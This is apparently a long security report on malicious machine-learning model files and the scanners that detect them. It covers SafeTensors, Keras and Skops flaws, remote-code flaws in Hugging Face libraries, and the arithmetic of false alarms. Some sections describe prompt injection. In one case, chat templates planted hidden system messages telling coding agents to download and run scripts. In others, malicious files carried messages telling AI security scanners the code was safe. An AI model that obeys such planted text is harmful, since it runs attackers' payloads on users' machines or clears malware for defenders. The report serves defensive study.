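Before making SafeTensors a default, Hugging Face commissioned a security audit together with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the company Stability AI. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week on the library and reported ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). They found no way for a SafeTensors file to run code when the library loads it.

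The most notable problem was that the loader did not check whether the tensors filled the whole file. An attacker could attach a second file to the end, so that one program would read the result as a SafeTensors model and another as a different model in Keras's format. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors made their own PDF report double as a ZIP archive containing example files. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject any file with extra data at the end.

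Another problem was in a script for converting PyTorch files to SafeTensors. It loaded the original file with unrestricted pickle, so converting a malicious model to make it safe would run the payload. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step, but users still have to decide whether to trust the original file.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems. The tenth was a minor issue with empty tensors, and fixing it would have broken compatibility with files that PyTorch produces.

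The audit is good evidence for the format, but it was short and is now more than three years old. The auditors found that the library's tests hardly covered malicious input, and Hugging Face added more tests in response. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. Another reason for confidence is that Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, such as the one in PyTorch's restricted loader.

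Avoiding pickle does not by itself make a loader secure. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, reports that an audit of ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices, produced 42 security findings, eight of them high severity. The audit also covered the software that runs the models, so this count is not directly comparable with the SafeTensors count. But most of the findings concerned how the software checked its input data, and inadequate checking is a risk for any format.

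### Weights alone and whole models

SafeTensors is simple partly because, like a state dict, it leaves out the model's architecture, so the user still needs Python code to define it. If a well-known library supplies that code, the user only has to trust the library, but if the model's publisher supplies it, the user still has to judge a stranger's code.

Other formats try to describe the whole model as data. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats that five major frameworks recommend. The important difference is how much a file can make the loader do.

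| Format | What it describes | What the file can choose |
|---|---|---|
| SafeTensors | Weights only | Names, shapes and values of tensors |
| XGBoost's JSON format | A model of one fixed type | The values in that model |
| ONNX | A sequence of mathematical operations | Operations from a predefined set |
| Keras's `.keras` format | Layers and how they connect | Python classes and functions, subject to checks |
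| Skops | A tree of Python objects | Python classes, functions and methods, subject to checks |

ONNX is a reasonable compromise for many users. It stores the whole model, but the file can normally use only operations that the ONNX software already provides. The scikit-learn documentation recommends it as the most secure option for people who only want to run a model. It is less suitable for further training, and many scikit-learn model types have no converter.

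### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, offer more flexibility. Their files are ZIP archives containing a JSON description, and the loader fetches the Python classes and functions that the description names. Both projects presented their format as a safer way to share a complete model. Keras's safe mode, which is on by default, blocks Python code saved inside Lambda layers, which let developers use any function as a layer. Skops relies on users to approve types it does not recognise.

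Digregorio and colleagues examined the source code of both libraries and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which could let a model file run an attacker's code.

| Library | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A file could name functions from outside Keras as layers | Version 3.9 accepts only a short list of trusted modules |
| Keras | A file could misuse Keras's own functions, including one that turns off safe mode | Keras now accepts only types designed for saving, and blocks several functions |
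| Keras | The loader silently ignored safe mode for files in the older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files too |
| Skops | The checks did not cover the method that a file asked for | Version 0.12.0 checks it and shows it to the user |
| Skops | The checks covered a module name that the loader then ignored | Version 0.12.0 requires the correct module name |
| Skops | The function that creates a model's documentation could silently switch to a pickle-based loader | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission |

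Four of the flaws worked through the JSON description. In the two involving HDF5 and the documentation function, the library instead fell back on an older format that can contain code.

The second Keras flaw resembles the attack that Kellas and colleagues worried about with their own lists of permitted functions. Soon after Keras restricted files to trusted modules, most of them its own, Digregorio and colleagues built a working attack from functions inside those modules. An allowlist of whole modules can therefore permit far more than its designers intended.

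JSON has no instructions of its own, but a loader can give a JSON file much the same power as a pickle. The JSON in a Keras or Skops file can name a function and supply its arguments, and the loader then calls the function. Such a file therefore behaves like code, and its safety depends on the loader's checks. SafeTensors also uses JSON, but its loader never uses a name in the file to look up a function.

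When Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's security team, which handles such reports for Keras, declined to fix it and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. In correspondence about the Keras flaws, the team also wrote: "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." It added that it did not speak for Keras's developers, who accepted the report and fixed the flaw. Their fix blocks a known attack, but there may be others.

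Security fixes also protect only the users who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras 2 versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer Keras 3 versions.

Hugging Face's scanners caught some of these attacks. Several weeks after the six flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a test file for each one, with the company's permission. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "unsafe" and two "safe". The sixth got no final label because one of its scans stayed in the queue. Both "safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The researchers also uploaded two Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and Hugging Face labelled both "unsafe".

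### Configuration files that lead to code

A repository can combine SafeTensors weights with custom loading code. The weight format gives no protection against that code, so the user relies on the `trust_remote_code` flag, which is off by default. In 2026, researchers reported several flaws that let a publisher's code run in Hugging Face's own libraries even with the flag off.

One of these flaws was in how transformers read a model's JSON configuration file. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that the library copied almost every field into its settings, including one meant only for internal use, which selected the software for the model's attention mechanism. If that field named a Hugging Face repository, transformers downloaded the Python package there and ran it, so a data file could make the loader fetch code,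 as with Keras.

The flaw affected only users who had installed the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security traced the flaw to version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, although *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Over the 187 days before the fix, users downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times but `kernels` only about 1.7 million times. The `kernels` figure is a better guide to how many installations were at risk.

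Version 5.3.0 blocks the field and a similar one. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any such package from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security notes that blocking two fields by name is a denylist and recommends an allowlist of the fields that a configuration file may set. Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, but the public vulnerability record appeared 81 days later. Until then, users could learn that the update was important only from a brief mention in the release notes.

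A second flaw undermined the flag more directly. When a user loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, transformers read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the publisher's configuration file and let it override the user's choice, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026).

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had a different weakness. Some of these models need custom code to connect their components, such as the part that processes the prompt and the part that produces the pixels. Zaban and Shani (2026) found in *FaceHugger* that diffusers checked for permission while downloading a repository but loaded the code in a later step. If the check missed code that the later step loaded, that code would run without permission.

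This could happen in three ways. The two steps used different rules to decide whether a repository contained custom code, so one could find code where the other found none. A publisher could also change the repository in the fraction of a second between the check and the main download. If a user loaded a model from a local folder, diffusers skipped the download and the check with it. Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. The release came six weeks after Zaban and Shani reported the first two flaws.

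Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in transformers that affects people who have read and approved a publisher's code. In some cases, the publisher can replace the code after transformers has read the configuration file, and transformers prints a warning and then runs the new version. Users can avoid this by requesting the specific version of the repository they reviewed.

All of these flaws were in features for running code from a repository. A loader that supported only the architectures built into its library would not need such features. Its users would have to wait for the library to add each new architecture, but few Hugging Face repositories contain custom loading code, so most models would be unaffected.

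### Instructions in chat templates

Even a language model with safe weights and a standard architecture usually comes with a chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model continues. The template adds markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. It may also add a system message, which gives the model general instructions that users often don't see.

Templates are small programs written in the Jinja2 language. They need loops to go through the messages and if-statements to handle different kinds of message. They run every time the model replies, and according to a conference talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, almost nobody inspects them.

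Many people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that stores the weights, settings and chat template in one file. Models in SafeTensors format have the same kind of template in a separate file, so switching formats does not remove the template.

One danger of a template is that it may be able to reach Python and execute code if the software runs it without restrictions. Cyber Security News reported a flaw of this kind in SGLang, a program for serving language models, which used the standard Jinja2 engine instead of the restricted one. Developers can fix this by switching to the restricted engine, which lets a template do little more than produce text.

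A template's text can also be the attack. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* demonstrated in 2025 that a template could add hidden instructions to a conversation. In November 2026, Malspark found attackers doing this on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files. The scan found that five of the GGUF repositories, about one in 45,000, were malicious. They had 2,428 downloads in total.

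Two of the five were the models described earlier. Their replies began with a command to start a program hidden after the last tensor, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders do not check. SafeTensors has rejected files with such extra data since the 2023 audit.

The templates in the other three models targeted coding agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the templates added a fake system message telling the agent to download and run a script. The added text did not appear in the chat window.

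The number of victims was probably well below 2,428. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person may download a model several times. Also, nothing would run unless a user copied the command or an agent with command-line access followed the hidden message.

By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. However, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads.

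### Why code scanners miss plain language

A scanner for executable code looks for things such as dangerous callables, known malware or program files. An instruction to a language model may contain none of these. It is an ordinary sentence inside a valid template, and the template engine only copies it into the conversation. Promptfoo's *Chat Template Hidden Instructions* gives this as the reason poisoned templates pass the usual malware and pickle scans.

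The harm occurs later, when the language model or the user acts on the sentence. A scanner would therefore have to judge what a model or person is likely to do after reading it. The scanner could search for words associated with shell commands, but a template for a coding agent may legitimately mention the command line. An attacker can also phrase the same request in many ways, so a list of forbidden phrases would have the same problem as a denylist of functions.

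Comparing templates is more promising. Many GGUF files are conversions of well-known models and should have the same template as the original. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a search for templates that differed from common or inherited patterns. The collection searched included 156,838 GGUF models in January 2026. People often modify templates to fix errors or support new tools, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. But reviewers can use differences to decide which templates to read, and most are short enough to read in full. Users can also avoid having to judge the supplied template by replacing it with one from the model's original developer.

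### What a data-only rule leaves to judge

If everyone shared weights in SafeTensors, attackers could no longer hide code in pickle files, the method behind most of the malicious models found so far. Researchers have searched pickle files most thoroughly, so other methods may be more common than these findings suggest. Still, SafeTensors offers a simpler guarantee than any scanner or restricted loader, because its loader does not run instructions from the file, whatever an attacker writes in it.

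The change would be harder for existing models because someone has to load each old pickle file to convert it. If the file contains only a state dict, PyTorch's restricted loader can usually load it safely. If it contains a whole model object, the library's maintainers may have to write new code that rebuilds the object from its weights and settings. Until they do, the person converting the file needs to trust it or use an isolated machine.

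Hugging Face has run a service that converts models to SafeTensors, so users don't have to load the old files themselves. But such a service is an attractive target, because it handles files from strangers and produces files that many people trust. HiddenLayer concluded that SafeTensors itself allowed safe loading, as far as it knew, but was concerned about the conversion service.

Storing weights in SafeTensors does not protect users who run malicious code from other files in the repository. In May 2026, an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model became one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, with over 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a Python script in the repository that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers.

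## The case for software that analyses how the code is used

Name-matching scanners and restricted loaders treat a YOLO model's call to `getattr` the same way as an attacker's, but a specialist can check the call's arguments and result. Much of this checking is mechanical in a pickle file, because a program can record every argument and follow every result without running anything dangerous. Software might therefore do a large part of the specialist's work in a few seconds per file.

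Existing tools differ in how much context they use. SafePickle analyses only the mix of instructions in a file. JFrog's scanner examines the code around a suspicious call, and DITTO follows the chain of operations that a risky call belongs to.

### Learning from the mix of instructions

SafePickle, which Ohayon and colleagues built, lists a file's pickle instructions without executing them and calculates what percentage of the total each type makes up. If 20 of a file's 1,000 instructions are REDUCE, the figure for REDUCE is 2%. Pickle has 68 types of instruction, so a file of any size becomes a list of at most 68 percentages.

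The researchers then trained several classifiers on files they had labelled as benign or malicious. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the percentages. The method can work because many malicious files contain little besides a payload, while a real model needs many instructions for handling data.

The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 648 benign and 79 malicious, and report an F1 score of 90.01% on them. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of malicious files that a detector catches:

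F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

A perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. The formula does not count benign files that the detector correctly passes, so passing thousands of easy ones does not raise its score.

The published rates fit a test on 16 malicious and 130 benign files, about a fifth of the collection, in which SafePickle caught 14 of the malicious files and wrongly flagged four of the benign ones. That gives an F1 of 28 ÷ 34, or 82.4%. The reported 90.01% is the average of that figure and the F1 for recognising benign files, 97.7%. The scores for PickleScan and some other tools in the same table are ordinary F1 scores, so the comparison overstates SafePickle's advantage over them. Even at 82.4%, SafePickle would have the highest score in the table.

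SafePickle did much worse on files from another source. Ohayon and colleagues tested the same classifier on the PickleBall collection and report an F1 of 81.22%, compared with 76.09% for PickleBall and 86.79% for PickleScan. But their table shows that SafePickle wrongly flagged 39.2% of the benign files, nearly twice the rate that PickleBall's developers measured for their own loader on almost the same models. SafePickle caught 93.0% of the attacks. Together these rates imply an F1 of about 59%, so the reported 81.22% seems to be a mistake.

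When the researchers trained the random forest on part of the PickleBall collection instead, it passed 96.15% of the benign files. The original classifier had probably learned what benign files in its own collection looked like, and flagged unfamiliar libraries.

SafePickle takes less than a millisecond to scan a file, and it detected all nine malicious files that the researchers had packaged in ways that defeat other scanners. It also detected five working attacks, including the one with the normal-looking scikit-learn imports.

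But the list of percentages contains no function names or arguments. Two files with the same mix of instructions get the same result, even if one calls a function that builds an array and the other calls one that deletes files. A small payload inside a large, otherwise genuine model barely changes the percentages. Ohayon and colleagues did not test against attackers who manipulate the mix, and leave this to future work. They published their dataset but not their code, which is proprietary.

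### Reading the code around a suspicious call

JFrog (2025) described a scanner that gets closer to a specialist's method. It extracts any code embedded in a model file and decompiles it into readable source code. It then converts the code into a standard form and checks how each suspicious function is used. For example, it clears the harmless `getattr` calls in YOLO models.

Analysing how code is used can also reveal attacks that function names would not. JFrog found a model that called a function from the transformers library, which other scanners had labelled safe because the function was obscure. The call downloaded and loaded a second model, which was malicious.

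Lambda layers in Keras models hold compiled Python code, and JFrog reported that other scanners marked any model with such a layer as "suspicious" without reading the code. More than 28,000 models on Hugging Face had that label, including a legitimate one with three million monthly downloads. Another model with the label started the Windows calculator, a common way to demonstrate that a file can run commands. JFrog's scanner decompiles the layer, so it can distinguish that model from one whose layer only does arithmetic.

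JFrog says that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from other scanners on Hugging Face. In the same post, it makes a separate claim about those other scanners, that more than 96% of the models pickle scanning flagged as "unsafe" were false positives. If scanners had flagged 1,000 models, the second claim would mean that over 960 of the flags were wrong. The first would mean that JFrog's scanner would clear about 920 of those 960.

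Both figures come from JFrog, which did not publish a test set or a false-negative rate with them, so outsiders cannot tell how many real attacks the scanner clears along with the false alarms. JFrog's current documentation, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, describes a similar two-stage process. The first stage finds code that runs when a model is loaded, and the second automatically checks whether that code is malicious. The page gives no error rates, and its list of supported file types does not include Python source files.

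Academic researchers have used related methods. MalHug, the detector Zhao and colleagues used to search Hugging Face, relies partly on taint analysis, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026). Taint analysis follows data from its source, such as a password file, to where the program uses it, such as an upload.

### How DITTO follows a file

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues published in 2026, uses this kind of tracing to record what a pickle file would do. It then uses a language model to judge whether that behaviour is consistent with rebuilding a saved model.

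1. DITTO starts the machine learning framework's own loader, which unpacks the file and finds the pickle instructions. DITTO takes over before the instructions run.
2. It simulates the pickle machine. Routine instructions, such as those that put a number on the stack, work as usual. When the file tries to import, call or alter something risky, DITTO creates a numbered placeholder instead and records what the operation was and what it used.
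3. It discards the routine steps. Starting from each risky operation, it finds the steps that produced the operation's inputs, then the steps that produced those inputs, and so on. Anything outside these chains goes.
4. It sends the remaining steps to a language model, which describes how the file uses each risky item and labels the use benign, malicious or uncertain. The language model then gives an overall verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious", with reasons.

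In its second step, DITTO uses PyTorch's table of permitted items to decide what counts as risky. It examines an item outside the table more closely, but the item's absence does not decide the verdict.

Placeholders also let DITTO handle the registry attacks that hid a function's name from ModelScan. DITTO records the change to the registry and links it to the later import, so the language model is given both.

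Qin and colleagues demonstrate the process on a malicious file that uses `eval`. Loading the file involves 258 recorded steps, which take up 42 kilobytes.

| Stage | What DITTO has |
|---|---|
| Import | Placeholder 4, which stands for `eval` |
| Call | A record that the file calls placeholder 4 with a piece of text containing Python code |
| Filtering | Two steps, the import and the call, in 8 kilobytes |
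| Judgement | "Likely malicious", because the file runs code that its publisher supplied as text |

PickleScan would also flag this file, but DITTO's report includes the text that `eval` would have run, so a reviewer can check the verdict by reading two steps instead of 258.

The same process clears files that name-matching scanners flag, including the European weather-forecasting model that uses `partial` and a file of training settings that uses `getattr`. In the settings file, DITTO found that `getattr` only looked up named options, such as how often to save the model. Nothing in either file went on to use the disk, the network or other programs.

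Under the language model's instructions, a benign model should run callables only to load its structure and weights, and any other action is malicious. This largely removes the need to judge intent, because telemetry and theft both count as malicious.

### Results on 1,051 models

Qin and colleagues ran DITTO three times on their benchmark. DITTO scanned every file and missed no attacks. On average, it wrongly flagged seven benign models, a false-positive rate of 0.7%, and its F1 score was 0.966. ModelScan, the best of the older scanners, had an F1 score of 0.776.

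The researchers then changed one part of DITTO at a time.

| Version | False positives | Missed attacks | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 | 0 | 0.966 | 4.2 |
| Default without filtering | 50 | 0 | 0.785 | 6.8 |
| With GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 | 0.830 | 1.5 |
| With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.1 |

Filtering reduces the average input to the language model by 89%, from about 255,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) to about 28,000. For one very large file, it cut the input from around 11 million tokens to fewer than 200,000. Without filtering, DITTO could not finish analysing eight of the models, and the number of false alarms rose sevenfold. The extra text described only routine steps, so it made the language model's task harder without adding useful evidence.

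The choice of language model made an even bigger difference. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, or 26%. Qin and colleagues explain that these were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. The instructions clearly count such a command as malicious, since printing a message is not part of loading a model, but GPT-4.1-nano seems to have applied a looser standard. Missing these demonstrations is less alarming than missing 24 models that steal data, but a demonstration and a real attack may differ only in the command they run. A company that wanted to block both would get very different protection from the two versions of DITTO.

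With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors. All three language models are small and inexpensive, so a stronger one might also do well, but the GPT-4.1-nano result shows that a company should test any replacement before relying on it. Providers regularly update and retire language models, so the company would need to repeat the test periodically.

DITTO is about 20 times slower than PickleScan. The language model accounts for 96% of DITTO's running time, and tracing takes 0.17 seconds. One computer running DITTO would need about two months to scan the six months of Hugging Face uploads that PickleScan could check in three days. A hub could divide the work among several machines, or run DITTO only on files that a faster scanner had not cleared.

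### What the benchmark leaves open

A score of no misses in 92 is compatible with an actual false-negative rate of up to about 3.2%, by the same calculation as before. That range assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the benchmark, which are not very varied. Of the 92 malicious files, 83 came from earlier studies. Qin and colleagues made the other nine, and seven of these contain the same harmless payload in different packaging.

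The researchers discovered the remaining two, the registry attacks, while studying older scanners, and then designed DITTO to handle them. No file in the benchmark came from an attacker who knew how DITTO works. A fairer test would give the tool to an independent team and ask them to defeat it.

The comparison with older scanners is also somewhat uneven. Hugging Face's scanners had failed on most of the benign models, so these models are harder than average for name-matching scanners. The researchers had also studied them before evaluating DITTO. The 0.7% rate might be higher on a fresh collection with unfamiliar libraries, as happened with SafePickle, or lower on ordinary files that every scanner passes.

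DITTO's coverage also depends on using the right loader. By default, it selects one by the file's extension, so an unusual extension can result in the wrong loader. Users who know which loader the model needs can specify it. DITTO relies on the framework to open the file safely, so it would not protect against a flaw in the framework's unpacking code.

### Why DITTO raised false alarms

Qin and colleagues read all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In seven of them, the language model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. When checking one Nvidia model, the language model correctly described code that rebuilds a standard object for holding program settings, and identified no malicious behaviour, but still answered "likely malicious".

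One possible cause is the order of the form that the language model fills in. In the published version, the overall verdict comes before the reasoning and the list of uses. A language model writes its answer in order, so it may choose a verdict before it has written out the evidence. It would be easy to test a different order. DITTO could also compare the verdict with the labels for the individual uses and repeat the analysis when they disagree.

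In the other 13 cases, the recorded steps did not contain enough information to show that the file was benign. One file rebuilt a NumPy array in the normal way, but the array's internal state was unusual and some of its details were missing. It was unclear whether the state was harmless, so the language model gave the cautious answer.

A human reviewer would look for the missing information in the library's source code, which DITTO does not read. DITTO relies on what the language model learned about the library in training, which may be little or nothing if the library is new or obscure. PickleBall analyses library source code, and its results could fill some of these gaps. A combined tool could give the language model a list of the functions a given class normally needs, and the model could then judge their arguments.

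### Text aimed at the analyser

A language model reads both its instructions and the evidence as text. Attackers can therefore put a message in the file telling the analyser that the code is safe. This technique is called prompt injection, and name-matching scanners are not vulnerable to it.

Attackers have already put messages to AI tools in other kinds of malicious software. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a malicious JavaScript package, downloaded nearly 19,000 times, that contained a sentence telling AI tools its code was legitimate. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a malicious file that began with a long message to any language model reading it.

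Qin and colleagues ran one preliminary test of this kind. They placed a payload among more than 800 steps from a benign model and added a message describing the payload as a normal part of starting PyTorch. DITTO still flagged the file, and the language model's explanation mentioned the deceptive message. The result is encouraging, but a single test is weak evidence of how DITTO would perform against an attacker who can try many messages. The researchers accept that a more sophisticated attack on a particular language model might succeed.

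Text can influence a verdict without containing any instructions. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that eight language models gave different security verdicts on identical code when details such as the author's reputation changed. DITTO's prompt leaves out the publisher's name and the model's description, which removes some of these influences, but it must include any text that the risky operations use, because that text may be the payload.

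Defenders can also treat a message aimed at a security tool as evidence of an attack, because nobody has a legitimate reason to put text in a model file that tells the tool what to conclude. Koi Security, which found the JavaScript package, says its scanner flagged the package because of the message.

DITTO's tracing is a further safeguard because it does not depend on the language model. The report includes the recorded steps whatever the verdict, and a message in the file cannot remove a risky call from those steps. But this helps only if someone reads the report, and few people will do so for files that DITTO has passed.

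DITTO also raises a privacy concern. Qin and colleagues ran the language model through an outside company's service, so part of each file's contents left their computer. Filtering limits how much DITTO sends, but a company with confidential models might prefer to run the language model on its own machines.

### Formats other than pickle

DITTO works only on pickle files, and its method would not carry over directly to Python code or other model formats.

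Ali and Case's ModelShield runs the model in isolation and supports 36 formats. Like ModelTracer, it records system calls, but it also works out whether each call came from the model or from other software on the machine. It then compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. For example, reading details of the processor may be a normal hardware check or the start of reconnaissance, and the calls before and after it help to show which.

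On the PickleBall collection, ModelShield raised no false alarms, and the attacks it missed did nothing harmful during the test. Ali and Case also used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. PickleScan detected 56% of the 41 and ModelScan 29%. This comparison doesn't measure how many attacks ModelShield missed, because it includes only the ones ModelShield found. The median ModelShield scan took 12.3 seconds.

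ModelShield also uses a language model, which analyses recorded behaviour afterwards and suggests new patterns. The language model does not judge individual files, and a person reviews each suggestion before adding it. A misleading message in a file could at worst produce a bad suggestion, which the reviewer could reject.

*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) proposes using a language model to review TensorFlow models that ordinary scanners have already passed. TensorFlow stores a model as a graph of operations, some of which can read files or send data. The language model would first identify these operations, then look for dangerous sequences, such as reading a file and sending its contents over the network. The proposal is reasonable, but the paper gives no error rates for it.

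### Language models as reviewers of custom loading code

This kind of reviewer would be most useful for custom loading code, which name-matching scanners and restricted pickle loaders do not cover. Language models can analyse Python, and they may be able to recognise ordinary machine learning code such as an attention mechanism or a weight download. However, no published study seems to have measured how well they separate malicious from benign loading code in model repositories. The large survey by Siddiq and colleagues used only conventional analysis tools.

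The closest evidence concerns Python packages, which developers download from PyPI. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 103 files, ten of them from malicious packages. It tried five prompt styles and varied the randomness of the models' answers.

The language models rarely missed many attacks, but they often flagged harmless code. In 51% of the combinations of language model, prompt and setting, more than half of the alerts were wrong. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 for a small open model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1, and none of the other 12 models averaged above 0.70.

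The prompt mattered almost as much as the language model. A plain request gave an average F1 of 0.74, while a prompt that included a few worked examples gave 0.23. One language model's score went from 0 to 1 when only the randomness setting changed. The test had just ten malicious files, so a few different answers can change a score considerably, and the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

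Custom loading code would probably be harder to review than the packages in these tests. The benign packages had at most 260 lines, and half of the malicious ones had 36 or fewer. The code for a new language model can exceed a thousand lines across several files, and Ryan and colleagues found that longer packages were harder to analyse. However, most of the language models they tested were small, and the strongest ones available in late 2026 might do much better.

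In a second test, Ryan and colleagues asked the language models to identify which features made 370 packages malicious. The language models were fairly good at recognising shell commands, but often missed features that depended on the author's purpose, such as harmless-looking functions added as a decoy. About two-thirds of their reports of suspicious network activity were wrong. Such errors are a particular concern for model repositories, where the code that loads a model often has a good reason to use the network.

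Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to select suspicious packages for human review, but not relying on them to explain what a malicious package does. A hub could use language models the same way for custom loading code. It would first need to measure how many attacks the model misses on real repositories, because human reviewers would not see those.

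## How many false alarms are tolerable

Protect AI and JFrog both scan models for Hugging Face, but they disagree about what a scanner should report. Protect AI treats any code that a model could run as unsafe, "regardless of intent". JFrog clears models whose code looks harmless and considers most of the other scanners' warnings false alarms. The underlying question is how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one attack. The answer depends on how much damage an attack would do and on arithmetic that people often get wrong.

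### From error rates to precision

A detector with a low false-positive rate can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert. Stefan Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that searches a computer system's activity records for signs of a break-in.

Axelsson began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease, so among a million people, 100 are sick. The test detects 99 of them, but it also gives a positive result for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore the base rate, the share of the population that has the disease.

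The same calculation, an application of Bayes' theorem, gives the precision of any detector:

Precision = (malicious share × share of attacks caught) ÷ (malicious share × share of attacks caught + benign share × false-positive rate)

Axelsson applied it to a small computer network with a million activity records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, precision would fall to 58%. If it caught them all but its false-positive rate rose to one in 1,000, precision would fall to 2%. When attacks are rare, false alarms affect precision far more than missed attacks do.

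Attacks are rare on model hubs too. Suppose a hub has a million pickle files, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner catches all 100. The table compares the false-positive rates that Qin and colleagues measured for PickleScan (28.7%) and DITTO (0.7%).

| | 28.7% false positives | 0.7% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | About 287,000 | About 7,000 |
| Real attacks flagged | 100 | 100 |
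| Share of alerts that are real | One in about 2,900 | One in 71 |
| Review time at one minute per alert | 4,800 hours | 120 hours |
| Review time at ten minutes per alert | 48,000 hours | 1,200 hours |

At ten minutes per alert, checking the first scanner's alerts would take about 27 reviewers a year, and checking the second's would take one reviewer about eight months. The real gap could be wider because DITTO's more detailed reports should be quicker to check.

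Even the better scanner would raise 70 false alarms for every attack it found. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of its alerts to be real.

### Why test sets make precision look better

In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, 92 of the 1,051 models are malicious. A scanner that flagged all 92 and 28.7% of the benign models would raise 275 false alarms, so one alert in four would be real. If it flagged only 0.7% of the benign models, it would raise seven false alarms and have a precision of 93%. On the imaginary hub, the same scanner, with the same error rates, had a precision of 1.4%. Its precision is lower there because the hub has about 10,000 benign files for each malicious one, compared with about ten in the benchmark.

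Researchers have good reason to build test sets like this, because they need plenty of attacks to measure how many a scanner misses. A collection with one attack per 10,000 files would need 920,000 files to include 92. The 727 files that Ohayon and colleagues collected contain an even larger share of attacks, about one in nine. Readers can use the error rates from such tests with some caution, but should recalculate the precision for wherever they plan to use the scanner.

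To do so, they need an estimate of how common attacks are. The next table applies the same two false-positive rates to the shares researchers have found on Hugging Face and other hubs, again assuming the scanner misses nothing.

| Collection | Malicious models or files | Alerts per real attack at 28.7% | Alerts per real attack at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues' benchmark | 92 of 1,051 | 4 | 1.1 |
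| Casey and colleagues' survey | 14 of 12,973 | 267 | 7 |
| Ali and Case's survey | 41 of 145,000 | 1,016 | 26 |
| Zhao and colleagues' survey | 91 of 705,991 | 2,227 | 55 |
| The imaginary hub | 100 of 1,000,000 | 2,871 | 71 |

The three surveys counted only the attacks their tools found, so the true shares are probably higher. If the tools missed half of the attacks, there would be about half as many alerts per real attack, but still more than 100 in all three surveys at the higher false-positive rate. Attacks in other formats may be even rarer, since Malspark's scan found only five malicious repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files.

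### What the labels on real models count

Hugging Face's own labels are a useful check on these calculations. Of the 8,859 labelled pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample of popular repositories, 2,998 were "caution" and 21 were "unsafe". All 21 "unsafe" labels, the most serious warnings, turned out to be false alarms.

Finding no attacks among only 21 files is compatible with up to about 13% of such warnings being real. Popular repositories are also an unlikely place to find attacks. If attacks were as common there as in Zhao and colleagues' survey, the whole sample would contain only about one.

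Estimates for the whole of Hugging Face are similar. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of "unsafe" labels are wrong, close to JFrog's figure of more than 96%. At those rates, between one in 25 and one in 50 "unsafe" labels is correct.

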